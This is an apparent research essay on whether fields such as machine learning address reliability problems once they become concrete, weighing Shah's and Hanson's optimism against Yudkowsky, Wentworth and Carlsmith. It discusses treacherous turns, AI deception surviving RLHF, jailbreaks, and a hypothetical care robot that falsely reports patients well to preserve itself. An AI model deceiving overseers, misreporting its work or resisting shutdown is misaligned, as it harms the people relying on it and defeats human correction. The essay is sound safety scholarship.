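# Do research fields turn to reliability problems once those problems become concrete?

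## What counts as a pivot and how its lag is measured

Researchers judge progress in their field by a few usual measures, such as accuracy on a standard test or whether a program does what the customer ordered. A product can do well on all of these and still have a serious flaw that none of them measures. Engineers and scientists have lived with such flaws for years or decades before large numbers of them started working on the problem, and in some fields that never happened. Some people in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, think mainstream researchers will take up safety problems once those problems appear in working systems. Others expect the response to come late, address only the symptoms, or follow incentives.

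Whether research fields turn to reliability problems once those problems become concrete affects how much early safety work is worth. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) summarizes conversations that the research group AI Impacts held with five relatively optimistic researchers. One of them, Adam Gleave, described a common feeling among AI researchers that there is little reason to work on the problem now, because there will be "naturally 100s of times more people" working on it nearer the time. Gleave still saw some value in laying foundations.

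*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a way to estimate the size of the loss. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises very roughly with the logarithm of x, the total researcher-years put in before the answer is needed. One more year of work therefore raises that chance by an amount roughly proportional to 1/x. An extra year adds about a hundred times as much if a few enthusiasts would put in 100 researcher-years anyway than if a whole field would put in 10,000.

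Cotton-Barratt applied the model to a choice between safety work for AI that arrives within two decades and safety work for AI that arrives in the five decades after that. He used guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By the median guesses, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario as to the late one, and the later problem would attract ten times as much total work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so an extra year of work on the early scenario looked about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was less likely. But guesses for the last factor ranged from 1.4 to 30, and using 1.4 lowers the product to about 0.46, which favors work on the later scenario.

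This discount applies to direct work on a problem. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt let work done now draw in more work later, and the median guesses then favoured the later scenario by about half. Toby Ord had made a similar distinction in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He wrote that a decade of specialist research may turn out to be work that "was going to get done anyway by mainstream AI research", but that early effort can keep its value if it changes a field's direction, brings people in, or starts a long series of steps that must be done in order. Because x counts only the work done before the deadline, how long researchers take to turn to a problem matters as well as how many do. Past cases are the obvious evidence on such delays, and in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) Shah, another of the five, said such cases could change his mind.

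### The terms

A *reliability problem* is a kind of failure in a field's products or findings that the field's usual measures of success do not detect. For example, a program may pass every test its makers run, yet let an intruder take control by typing in more text than the programmer allowed for.

A problem is *concrete* when somebody can demonstrate it on existing systems or data, rather than argue for it in theory. For example, a flaw in how a program handles overlong text becomes concrete when somebody enters such text and takes over the machine. A laboratory demonstration is enough, even if no user has yet come to harm.

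A *pivot* is a lasting rise in the share of a field's work that addresses the problem. If 1% of software papers address it in one decade and 5% do in each of the next two, the field has pivoted. One crowded conference session after a scandal would not count.

A *surface fix* removes the visible symptom but leaves the cause. For example, a software maker might block the exact text that an intruder used, while the program still mishandles every other overlong input. Shah described the same worry to AI Impacts, that people "fix the surface-level problem and then just redeploy it".

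### Five dates

A *lag* is the number of years between two dates in a problem's history, and it means little until one says which two. Five dates serve for every case:

1. First description: somebody states the problem where specialists can find it.
2. Working demonstration: somebody shows it on a real system or real data.
3. Public harm: people outside the field suffer from it, and the cause becomes known.
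4. Research surge: the share of the field's work on the problem starts its lasting rise.
5. Fix in general use: most of the people at risk have a remedy that removes the cause.

Leaded petrol shows how much the measured lag depends on the choice of start and end dates. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a European Environment Agency volume of hazard histories, gives the dates. People have known since Roman times that lead damages the nervous system. In 1925, when American companies were bringing leaded petrol to market, many experts warned of the likely effects on health. For several decades afterwards, almost nobody outside the industry and its paid researchers studied the matter. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists showed that people carried hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution, and the phase-out began in the 1970s. The lag to the start of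 the phase-out was perhaps a decade from the independent measurements, about half a century from the 1925 warnings, and some two thousand years from the first knowledge of the harm. If the end date is instead 2012, by which time nearly all countries had given up leaded petrol, the lag from the 1925 warnings is 87 years.

Medical researchers have run into the same problem. They often repeat that evidence takes 17 years to reach patients, but *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) found three separate 17-year estimates, each for a different interval. One ran from original research to use in practice, another traced citations back through four generations of papers on the care of newborn babies, and the third ran from a drug's discovery to its sale. Few of the 23 papers in the review were comparable, and only one followed a finding all the way to its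 use in practice.

*How long does biomedical research take?* (Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2015) proposed a remedy, and the five dates are a coarser version of it. The paper cut nearly 200 possible markers to 11. Each marker had to have a clear date, be informative about the delay, and be obtainable from generally available information. The paper also put research and clinical practice on separate tracks because the two overlap. Its last marker is the point at which a treatment becomes standard practice, but it offers no general rule for identifying that point, which "will vary by intervention". "Fix in general use" has the same weakness, so each case needs its own judgement about when most people had the fix.

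The date a problem was first described is also uncertain. Once a problem becomes famous, people search for earlier mentions of it, and the oldest remark that fits becomes the "first description". This lengthens the measured lags of famous problems in particular.

Fixed dates can rule out a public harm as the cause of a research surge if the surge came first. If the harm came first, the dates are much weaker evidence that it caused the surge, which may owe more to new funding or to a demonstration that happened to come out in the same year.

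### Share against count

Suppose a field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000, while its papers on reliability increase from 10 to 200. The number of reliability papers has risen twentyfold, but their share of the field has only doubled, from 1% to 2%. If the field's interests had not changed, it would still have published 100 reliability papers.

Growth on this scale is real. Odd Erik Gundersen's field of AI reproducibility offers a count: 

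*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. (One of the five did not meet in 2014, which slightly exaggerates the growth.) A topic whose share of papers stayed constant over that decade would have ten times as many papers at the end, and its researchers could easily have felt that the field was turning to their topic. *Brainrot* (2026) counted about 600 safety papers at top AI venues in 2022, or 9% of the total, and over 2,000 in 2025, or about 12%. At a constant 9%, there would have been roughly 1,500 safety papers in 2025, so growth of the whole field accounts for most of the increase.

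A topic's share of a field's papers can hold steady while the work within that topic changes completely. In the safety papers that *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified, work on understanding models fell from 55.9% in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. The share for "safety" could therefore rise while the share for a particular safety problem falls. Share measures whether a field has turned towards a problem, but the number of papers is a better guide to the field's chances of solving it. Cotton-Barratt's x is an amount of work, and 200 papers may solve a problem that 10 could not, however large the rest of the field has grown.

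### Attention, solution and practice

A surge of research on a problem, a solution to it and a change in practice can each occur without the others. People often assume that a surge means the problem is solved, or that everybody has adopted a solution once it exists.

In the late 1960s and 1970s, over 700 miles of water pipes in New England were lined with plastic containing the solvent PCE, which leached into the drinking water. Scientists had already published a good deal on the hazards of PCE, and David Ozonoff, who wrote up the case for the European Environment Agency, concludes that this research was available but nobody acted on it. Medicine has the same gap between knowledge and action on a larger scale. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites a study of high-impact basic research with clear medical promise, in which only a quarter of the papers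 had led to a clinical trial after 20 years.

A solution can also go unused. When American companies chose lead as their petrol additive, they had an alcohol additive that worked just as well and that experts judged cleaner.

Practice can change even when nobody has solved a problem. Doctors gave heart attack patients lidocaine as a preventive for 25 years with no evidence that it worked, according to a study that Morris and colleagues reviewed. Practice can also improve before experts accept the reason for the change. During the London cholera outbreak of 1854, the physician John Snow got the authorities to remove the handle of the Broad Street water pump. According to the European Environment Agency's 2001 report *Late lessons from early warnings*, most of the relevant scientists thought that cholera travelled through the air, and Robert Koch didn't announce the discovery of the bacterium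 until 30 years later.

### What case histories leave out

The two *Late lessons* volumes are a natural place to look for long lags. The first opens with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust injured people who breathed it. The British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, when asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom. In the same volume, the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* reports that the gap between identifying a problem and acting on it was years or decades in many of the cases and over a century in some.

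Part of this delay came from research starting late. Vets identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986. The British government's early position relied on the belief that cows did not pass the disease to their calves, but researchers only began to test that belief in 1989. They eventually found that cows did pass it on. In 1967 an expert committee raised concerns about antibiotic resistance from livestock farming, and nobody followed them up until the 1990s. The editors suspect that people presumed evidence of harm would "emerge of its own accord and in good time". Optimists about AI safety expect something similar of AI's problems.

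Regulators and companies, however, caused most of the delay. In many of the cases, adequate information existed well before anyone took decisive action, so a century between warning and ban does not show that the researchers were slow. Vinyl chloride, a raw material for plastics, is a mixed case in the second volume. Companies hid early signs of harm to workers in the 1950s and 1960s, but the chemical industry responded very promptly once researchers published evidence of liver cancer.

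The choice of cases also limits what the volumes can show. All fourteen histories in the first volume are "false negatives", hazards that governments and others took to be harmless until the evidence of harm came in, so a hazard dealt with in its first year would have had no chapter. The collection shows that long lags happen and how they come about, but it cannot show how common they are. Many of the authors had also taken part in the events, so they know their cases very well, but they are also people whose warnings proved right. Joe Farman, for example, who wrote the chapter on ozone-destroying chemicals, had discovered the ozone hole.

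False alarms are harder to find. For the first volume, the editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, reviewed 88 alleged cases and accepted four as false alarms: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. They classed about a third of the 88 as real risks and found the evidence on another third still unsettled. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, had criticized an earlier publication of this count, arguing that its criteria could label a non-existent risk as real, for instance by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. That objection seems serious, and four in 88 is a poor guide to how often alarms are false.

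Hansen and Tickner's count is a worse guide for research fields because it includes a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on it. That excludes the supposed links between coffee and pancreatic cancer and between the MMR vaccine and autism. Researchers can spend years on a scare that no regulator ever acts on. The first volume also mentions the Y2K bug, the fear that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium, as a possible false alarm. Such cases are hard to classify because when nothing breaks after a large repair effort, the outcome doesn't show whether the repairs worked or the danger was small.

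We also can't know how a case would have gone without the people who warned early. Snow had published a pamphlet on how cholera spreads five years before the London outbreak, and he was already comparing the city's water supplies when it began. The authorities took the handle off the pump the day after he recommended it, which makes the field look quick to respond to a concrete problem. Without his earlier work, they might not have acted until Koch identified the cholera bacterium decades later, or somebody else might have noticed the pump within the week.

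## The case for expecting researchers to act once problems appear

The case for relying on mainstream researchers comes largely from interviews that AI Impacts held in 2019. Four of the speakers were Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI; Paul Christiano, who works on getting AI systems to do what people want; Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University; and Adam Gleave. Shah later summarized the views the four shared. They were not convinced by the traditional arguments that AI will end in catastrophe, and they thought sudden leaps in AI unlikely. They expected making AI safe to become easier as people learned more about powerful systems. They also expected researchers in machine learning, the field that builds AI systems by training them on data, to try to fix safety problems as the evidence came in.

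Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. AI improves gradually, so no system is far more capable than the one before it.
2. AI systems therefore fail in mild ways before any of them can fail catastrophically.
3. Researchers notice the mild failures and understand what they are seeing.
4. Researchers then repair the causes and not only the symptoms.
5. Nobody gains by deploying a system that would destroy its makers, so developers have reason to be careful.

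Shah held all five. Christiano, Hanson and Gleave each relied on some of them, and Hanson drew a different conclusion.

### Gradual progress and early failures

Shah uses "gradual" to mean without big leaps in ability, so gradual progress could still be fast. He told AI Impacts that it could include an AI twice as capable as a human, followed by others three and four times as capable, but not an AI that was twice as capable for a few months and then suddenly 10,000 times as capable.

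Hanson offered the most evidence for this step, arguing in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that most innovation comes in small pieces. He noted that citations to research papers follow much the same distribution in every field, with the most cited papers receiving a fairly small share of the total. The best available locomotives also improved rather smoothly since about 1800. According to Shah, Gleave gave a reason specific to AI, which was that the field seemed to be advancing through more computing power rather than fundamental insights.

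If AI progresses smoothly, mild failures should come before severe ones. Shah argued that an AI system that intended harm would have to deceive people, because otherwise they would switch it off. He would therefore be very surprised if nobody had already caught a weaker system deceiving people. Hanson compared AI to cars, whose crashes are frequent, local and small enough for engineers to learn from. He acknowledged that some problems give no such warning, and said the big question about AI risk was how many of its problems would be like that.

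Christiano was less sure of this step. In Shah's summary, he listed the possibility of a "treacherous turn" among the main arguments for doom. In such a turn, an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop behaving well. He thought the argument could fail at several points, and said that a harmless treacherous turn by a weaker system could change his mind. According to Bergal (2019), Christiano would also watch how future systems respond to simple oversight.

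Researchers must also correctly identify mild failures. When Asya Bergal of AI Impacts asked whether developers might mistake deception for an ordinary error, Shah said that hidden information would look odd enough to investigate, but admitted he had no particular argument for this. In the comments on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, a short post about the interview, a colleague identified only as DF thought people would notice deception early but might wrongly believe they had fixed it, and a single person in charge of a big team could then deploy the system. Shah replied that shareholders, governments, laws and public opinion constrain such people, but agreed that this did not rule the scenario out. Gradual progress gives researchers more chances to notice a failure, but they can still be wrong about whether they have fixed it.

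### Why researchers would fix the cause

Shah's main evidence was that research on fairness took off after people noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair. This is evidence that researchers turned to the problem, but it does not show that they removed its cause, and Shah did not say that they had.

Gleave expected AI researchers to solve safety problems eventually. He saw about a 10% chance that the problem is as hard as a caricature of the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a pessimistic research group, suggests. In that caricature, any design not based on mathematical principles is unsafe. According to Shah, Gleave would worry less if AI researchers took up more of these problems unprompted, and more if developers started acting as if they were in an arms race.

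Christiano was optimistic more because he thought the problems were tractable than because of the people working on them. He thought that researchers usually solve a clean algorithmic problem or prove it impossible within ten years, and that messier problems tend to break down into long lists of fairly easy tasks. Even a proof of impossibility would be useful, because it would help people agree not to build the dangerous system. Shah objected that AI risk is not a clean problem, since nobody can state it formally without relying on intuitive ideas such as "trying to do something". If Shah is right, solving it may take longer than ten years, and researchers who start promptly could still finish too late.

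Shah also thought developers had little to gain from cutting corners, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else and a small lead brings only a little more power. Suppose two developers are level, so that each expects half the influence over the future if humanity survives, and the chance of survival is 90%. Each has an expected share of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If one of them cuts corners, raising its share to 52% but lowering the chance of survival to 85%, its expected share falls to about 0.44. But if cutting corners would raise its share to 60%, its expected share would rise to 0.51.

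The argument therefore holds only if developers gain little from being ahead, as Shah accepted. He would worry more if racing a little harder made a developer much more likely to gain a decisive advantage over the others. He would also worry more if the danger was real but some developers didn't believe in it, because they would ignore the risk.

### What the 90% covers

When Shah was asked how likely things were to go well without further safety work by people like himself, he said 80 to 90%, then settled on 90%. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019), a short post about the interview, described this as the chance that AI systems "will be safe without additional intervention". Shah meant something narrower, and in the comments he endorsed a version limited to human extinction caused by AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with people. That version leaves out,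 for example, a future in which people slowly hand the economy over to AI and lose control of it without any deception.

Shah's estimate also assumes a narrow scenario, in which the AI safety field vanished but its past work remained, as did conscientious AI researchers. It therefore doesn't cover a world in which nobody had ever done early safety work. He warned against taking the number too seriously, since on another day he might have said 80% or 95%.

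Shah put the chance of doom at 70% or perhaps more if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, though he trusted this figure even less than his 10% estimate of the overall risk. Together, the two estimates imply that he gave such a jump at most about a one-in-seven chance, because 0.7 × 1/7 is already 10%. Someone who accepted his 70% but thought a sudden jump as likely as not would have to put the overall risk at 35% or more. So most of the disagreement between Shah and a pessimist could come from how likely they think a sudden jump is, rather than from how they expect researchers to behave.

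Christiano estimated a different quantity, the loss in the future's expected value from AI risk. In Shah's summary, he put this loss at roughly 10% and estimated that a concerted effort by people who care about the long term could reduce it to 5%. He considered that effort very valuable, so someone can be optimistic about mainstream researchers and still think early work is worthwhile.

Shah couldn't explain why he and the pessimists had such different intuitions about whether researchers would fix the causes of problems. He told AI Impacts that historical cases could change his mind, as could studies of how AI researchers deal with problems now. Both are evidence about whether the AI community would handle problems by default, which he called an important crux between himself and others.

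### Tolerable flaws and grave ones

A reader of Shah's summary replied that machine learning researchers tend to apply random fixes until something seems to work. The reader gave the example of image generators, which researchers judged until about 2014 mainly by likelihood, roughly the probability that a model gives to real images. Researchers then developed generative adversarial networks, which learn to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The pictures were so convincing that researchers invented new measures of quality and stopped using likelihood. People realized only later that the new models did terribly on likelihood and left out entire classes of images. The reader thought that most later attempts to fix this were hacks, and that researchers might likewise patch safety problems just enough to continue working on more powerful systems.

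Shah agreed that the field often works like this, but only where the results don't immediately matter. For example, people who want attractive pictures may not care much about missing variety. He asked whether researchers would ignore extremely compelling evidence that any AI system trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would kill everyone. If they would not, then whether a field neglects a problem depends on how bad it is and how strong the evidence is. He thought existing problems with AI were real but not that bad, while the long-term dangers would be very bad but were not obviously real. If those dangers are real, he expected better evidence to appear and people to take them seriously when it did.

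Shah read the fairness case the same way. In his view, companies kept deploying unfair systems because the benefits exceeded the harm, not because anyone thought the problem was solved. He thought this was the right decision for society.

This reply would be seriously weakened if a field had accepted evidence of a grave harm and still treated only the symptoms for years. Testing it requires a measure of harm that is independent of the field's response, such as deaths or money lost. Otherwise, any neglected flaw can count as minor because people neglected it. A thorough repair of a flaw that had done little damage would be weaker evidence against the reply, since it would suggest that something other than harm had prompted the repair.

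Who suffers also matters, because Shah's test includes both harm to society and harm to the people who decide whether to deploy a system. The two can differ widely, as when leaded petrol harmed the public while the companies that sold it made money. Extinction would kill the developers too, so a field's neglect of harm to outsiders is weaker evidence against Shah's view than its neglect of harm to its own members.

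The condition about evidence is hard to meet when only research can supply strong evidence and researchers wait for that evidence before they start. A grave problem can then remain unproven for a long time, as happened with leaded petrol. Shah's answer depends on AI systems producing the evidence through ordinary use, without anyone having to look for it.

### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson's argument is mainly about when effort is most useful. He told AI Impacts that people will know more about AI later, and that resources saved now will be available then. He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. They would not have known what to work on.

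Hanson said that engineers do anticipate failures that never happen, but they almost always start from a concrete design. Before building a nuclear plant, they go through the plans, ask what would happen if a pipe burst or a strut broke, alone or together, and then change the design. Nobody can do this with an abstract description of a plant. In Cotton-Barratt's model, Hanson's point lowers the relevance of present work to a distant problem, however many people work on that problem later.

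He wanted some people to work on AI risk, since somebody must keep asking whether the time has come. He thought 100 people were probably enough to think in general terms about what might go wrong, and that even ten might do. He also feared that if thousands of people warn about AI too soon, nobody will listen when the danger is close. Enthusiasts have said for 50 years that now is the time to colonize space, and the public has learned to ignore them.

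Hanson accepted one exception. If AI could arrive suddenly, at an unknown time and beyond anyone's influence, people would have to prepare early. He thought this unlikely and expected human-level AI to be at least a century away. AI has since advanced much faster than that estimate suggests, and engineers can now study the failures of concrete systems. By Hanson's reasoning, direct work on those systems is no longer premature, though his doubts about preparing for problems nobody has seen yet still apply. He still holds his position, and in *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022) he complained that it seemed years since others in the debate had engaged with him. The writer Richard Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson puts the chance of a fast AI takeoff ending the world below 1%.

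Hanson told AI Impacts that computer security experts are suitably cautious and roughly right in their warnings, but that most firms ignore them because they have more immediate business concerns. This counts against the optimists' fourth step. It doesn't undermine Hanson's own argument, because effort can be worth more later even if people then fail to make it. It does weaken Shah's argument, unless the losses from poor security were small enough to tolerate.

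### Shah's position in December 2025

Robert Wiblin, of the podcast 80,000 Hours, interviewed Shah on 4 December 2025. By then Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) He still saw no compelling argument that AI would turn catastrophically against people by default, though he found it plausible enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it. He also still expected to see many of the problems in advance.

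He had qualified several of the steps. He said that AI abilities grow smoothly with the computing power and labour put into them, but could grow very fast in calendar time once AI systems do much of the research. He expected safety research to speed up in the same way, because it resembles other AI research, but he was much less confident that governments and other overseers would keep up. A model's tendency to misbehave is also less predictable than its abilities, because small changes late in training can make it differ a good deal from one model to the next. A run of well-behaved models is therefore weaker evidence that the next one will behave well than steady progress in ability would suggest.

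Shah also acknowledged that AI systems will at some point become strong enough to take over, and that safety methods tested before that point must still work after it. A system that knew when it would reach that point could behave well until then. He still thought researchers could make progress beforehand on the underlying problems, such as how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors.

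By this time, researchers had published examples of AI models lying and scheming. Shah had looked into the details and told Wiblin that most of the examples did not much resemble the real danger, a competent AI pursuing an ambitious goal of its own. He may well have been right about those cases. But in 2019 he had expected people to recognize early deception as a clear problem, and the early examples were open to dispute.

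Shah's account of working inside a company also makes thorough repairs look harder. A model like Google's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change meant to improve safety can interfere with any of the others. He said that companies care about safety but can do only a few things for it at a time, and that outsiders might do best to think of them as apathetic. When a problem appears after release, developers mostly adjust separate filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs rather than change the model itself. These filters are a surface fix, and Shah said they could not solve everything.

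Other parts of the interview support Shah's reply about the size of the harm. For a time, critics took "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, as proof that companies could not control their models. Shah said that Google DeepMind had not tried to stop them, because its models were too weak for misuse to be a serious worry. The company started working on defences once its models were capable enough for misuse to matter. He also described a former survey of the company's researchers about what had changed their minds about safety. With perhaps one exception, they named an improvement in what AI could do, such as the release of GPT-4, rather than a failure.

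## The case for expecting a late or superficial response

Shah's critics dispute different parts of his argument. Readers of his summary of the 2019 interviews doubted that researchers would fix the causes of problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that people will ever agree it is time to act, and argues that the worst problems will first appear when it is too late to fix them. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, accepts that developers will probably solve the problems everyone can see, but thinks this could leave less time for less obvious ones.

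### Patches that leave the cause

The reader who brought up image generators was disputing Shah's premise that researchers would fix the causes of problems. Generative adversarial networks prevailed because their images looked better, and researchers stopped using likelihood, a measure that would have exposed the missing classes of images. Likelihood is the product of the probabilities that a model assigns to each real image. If a tenth of the real images show dogs and the model never draws dogs, it assigns every dog image a probability close to zero, which makes the product extremely small however well the model draws everything else. Someone looking through the model's pictures sees only good pictures of cats and may never think to check for dogs.

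Likelihood was also hard to calculate for the new networks, which made it easy to drop. The reader said that even PresGAN, a later network designed to fix the omissions, did far worse on likelihood than variational autoencoders, a rival family of models that produce blurrier pictures.

In a second comment, the reader said that the example was mainly about delay. It took a while for anyone to notice the missing images, longer for the flaw to become common knowledge, and longer still for anyone to work on it. Meanwhile, an engineer could have used one of these networks believing that it covered all the data. Shah's answer, that variety may not have mattered much to users, explains why nobody hurried to repair the flaw, but not why people took so long to notice it. People could overlook a dangerous flaw in the same way.

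Shah had asked for a case in which a quick fix did real damage. The reader offered Uber's self-driving test cars, one of which killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's developers worried that the software would brake hard for hazards that did not exist, so they made it hold back planned braking for one second after it detected an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. If even full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the car sounded a warning and slowed down gradually. The reader thought the real problem was that the software could not reliably tell dangerous situations from safe ones, which the delay did not fix. The example shows people applying a surface fix where lives were at stake, but the crash had other causes too, including an inattentive operator, and it involved one company's engineers rather than a research field.

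Shah had thought that people who work on self-driving cars were extremely careful because the risks were so obvious. The discussion led him to restate his view. He now expected researchers to take safety more seriously if they believed AGI was near and there was a case in which an AI system "deliberately" did something its makers did not want. Those conditions are much narrower than simply having evidence of a flaw.

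A patch can also make a problem worse by hiding it. John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the software fails silently and nobody works on the failures. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same defect. In this method, people rate an AI system's behaviour, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. The training removes some of the faults that raters notice but also favours those they regularly overlook. An organization could see a problem early, train the system until the problem seemed to be gone, and be left with a problem that was harder to detect.

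Wentworth argues that when companies reward people for hiding problems, as they do all the time, the problems often come out only after a disaster. He says humanity has survived this because 20th-century disasters were not big enough to kill everyone. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that no bureaucracy can reliably tell real solutions from fake ones until there is a mature science of AI, which would limit how well better judges could catch fake repairs.

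### No agreed signal

Shah also assumed that researchers would recognize early failures for what they were. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the signs will always be open to dispute. He starts with an experiment, published by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley in 1968, in which groups of three students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of the eight groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

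Yudkowsky's explanation is that people fear looking foolish and take each other's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He argues that there will be no such signal for AGI. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. Sceptics can explain away any later achievement the same way.

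Yudkowsky also doesn't expect experts to see AGI coming. By his account, Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but he and his brother flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he oversaw the first one three years later. Yudkowsky also describes a conference where most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

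He also lists what leading researchers had said would convince them that AGI was close: seeing how to build it with their current tools, no longer finding their work difficult, or finding an AI system impressively smart in conversation. He thought none of these would happen before AGI itself. Many people now find chatbots smart in conversation but still disagree about what this means. One later reader of the essay asked whether ChatGPT was therefore already an AGI or whether the impression was wrong.

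This argument is about the arrival of AGI, which is not quite what Shah's case depends on. Researchers could agree that present systems deceive their users, and work on the problem, while disagreeing about whether AGI is five or fifty years away. But Shah's restated trigger included a belief that AGI is near, and Yudkowsky says people will never share that belief in time.

Yudkowsky doubts that even a clear shock would help much. Under his "law of continued failure", an institution that is getting something badly wrong will not suddenly get it right after the next disaster. He argues that a country incompetent enough to protect all its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords in plain text will not fix the problem after a hundred million passwords leak. This claim is easier to test against past cases than the one about fire alarms, because many fields have had such shocks.

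Katja Grace (2021), of AI Impacts, agrees that embarrassment makes people too slow to respond to danger, but she thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was ringing. She suspects that alarms mostly help when they wake people up, give them an excuse to leave, or are backed by somebody in authority who requires them to go. People usually respond to dangers without such a signal. A few worry early and accept the embarrassment, others look into the matter, and concern grows as evidence accumulates.

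Grace's examples include two in which scientists acted on incomplete evidence. In 1976, nine years before Joe Farman's team announced the ozone hole, the American National Academy of Sciences reported strong support for the theory that certain industrial chemicals, the CFCs, were destroying the ozone layer. Several national bans followed. Concern about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, began with a few people worried about particular experiments and led to the Asilomar conference on the risks, though other scientists objected until the end. Grace partly relied on a quick look at Wikipedia, so these cases show that early action happens but not how often. A commenter on her essay thought there was very little evidence of people coordinating well before a danger arrives, and gave the international response to Covid as a counterexample. Grace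 concedes that the usual process is not obviously good enough for AI.

### Problems that appear too late

Yudkowsky also disputes the premise that mild failures come before severe ones. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that many of the problems of a superintelligent system will not appear in systems weak enough to be safe. He thinks people could solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he expects the "first critical try" at controlling a dangerous system to depend on immature methods. He compares them to the sigmoid, the function most neural networks used for decades to compute each unit's output, until researchers discovered and popularized a simpler alternative called ReLU.

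In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. A problem that first appears at that point would become concrete too late for people to fix it.

The reader who cited Uber had a related worry. The Chernobyl accident frightened the public and the industry into making reactors very safe, but an AI accident that frightening might require a system almost capable of a global catastrophe. Researchers would then have little time to act on the warning before the catastrophe. Shah thought a much smaller accident would be enough. He imagined an elder care robot that falsely reports that all its patients are well to preserve its own existence, until somebody dies and people find out why.

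Wentworth adds that some problems stay hidden because nobody looks for them or because they develop slowly. Someone might ask an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator, find that it works, and share the plans without asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Testing the generator would not lead them to ask. His historical example is leaded petrol, whose harm would have taken decades to show up in a laboratory test. The example is weaker than it looks, because experts in 1925 predicted the harm from what they already knew about lead. They lacked a demonstration, so the example better shows how little a theoretical warning can achieve.

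Wentworth argues that people should concentrate on cases where trial and error fails, because humanity probably survives the others. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that trial and error has an 80% chance of working for AI, and that the risk of catastrophe is 1% if it works and 50% if it doesn't. The total risk is then 0.8% + 10% = 10.8%, and about 93% of it comes from the case where trial and error fails. Someone could therefore expect researchers to solve most AI problems by trial and error and still think that early work should go to the problems that can't be solved that way.

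Carlsmith replies that people can learn a lot before any critical try, by running experiments and perhaps by catching weaker AI systems attempting to take over. People also sometimes succeed at complex things the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising where the stakes are lower but the conditions are similar enough. He recognizes that the pessimists' main worry is that nobody can do this with AI. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that the first critical try has to succeed but, like Carlsmith, thinks earlier experiments and failures can teach people something about alignment.

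The value of early practice depends on how closely weak systems resemble dangerous ones. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a response to Wentworth, considers whether developers could start with a somewhat powerful AI system that accepts correction in familiar conditions and carefully work towards one that always accepts it. It still calls trying to build a superintelligence of this kind reckless and likely to fail.

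### Visible problems and the date of deployment

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) concedes more to the optimists than the other critics do. He calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and government policymakers can easily understand it, and assumes that they are unlikely to allow deployment of an AI system while such a problem remains unsolved. An *illegible* problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders and policymakers may allow deployment without a solution. Legibility is a matter of degree, but he uses two categories for simplicity.

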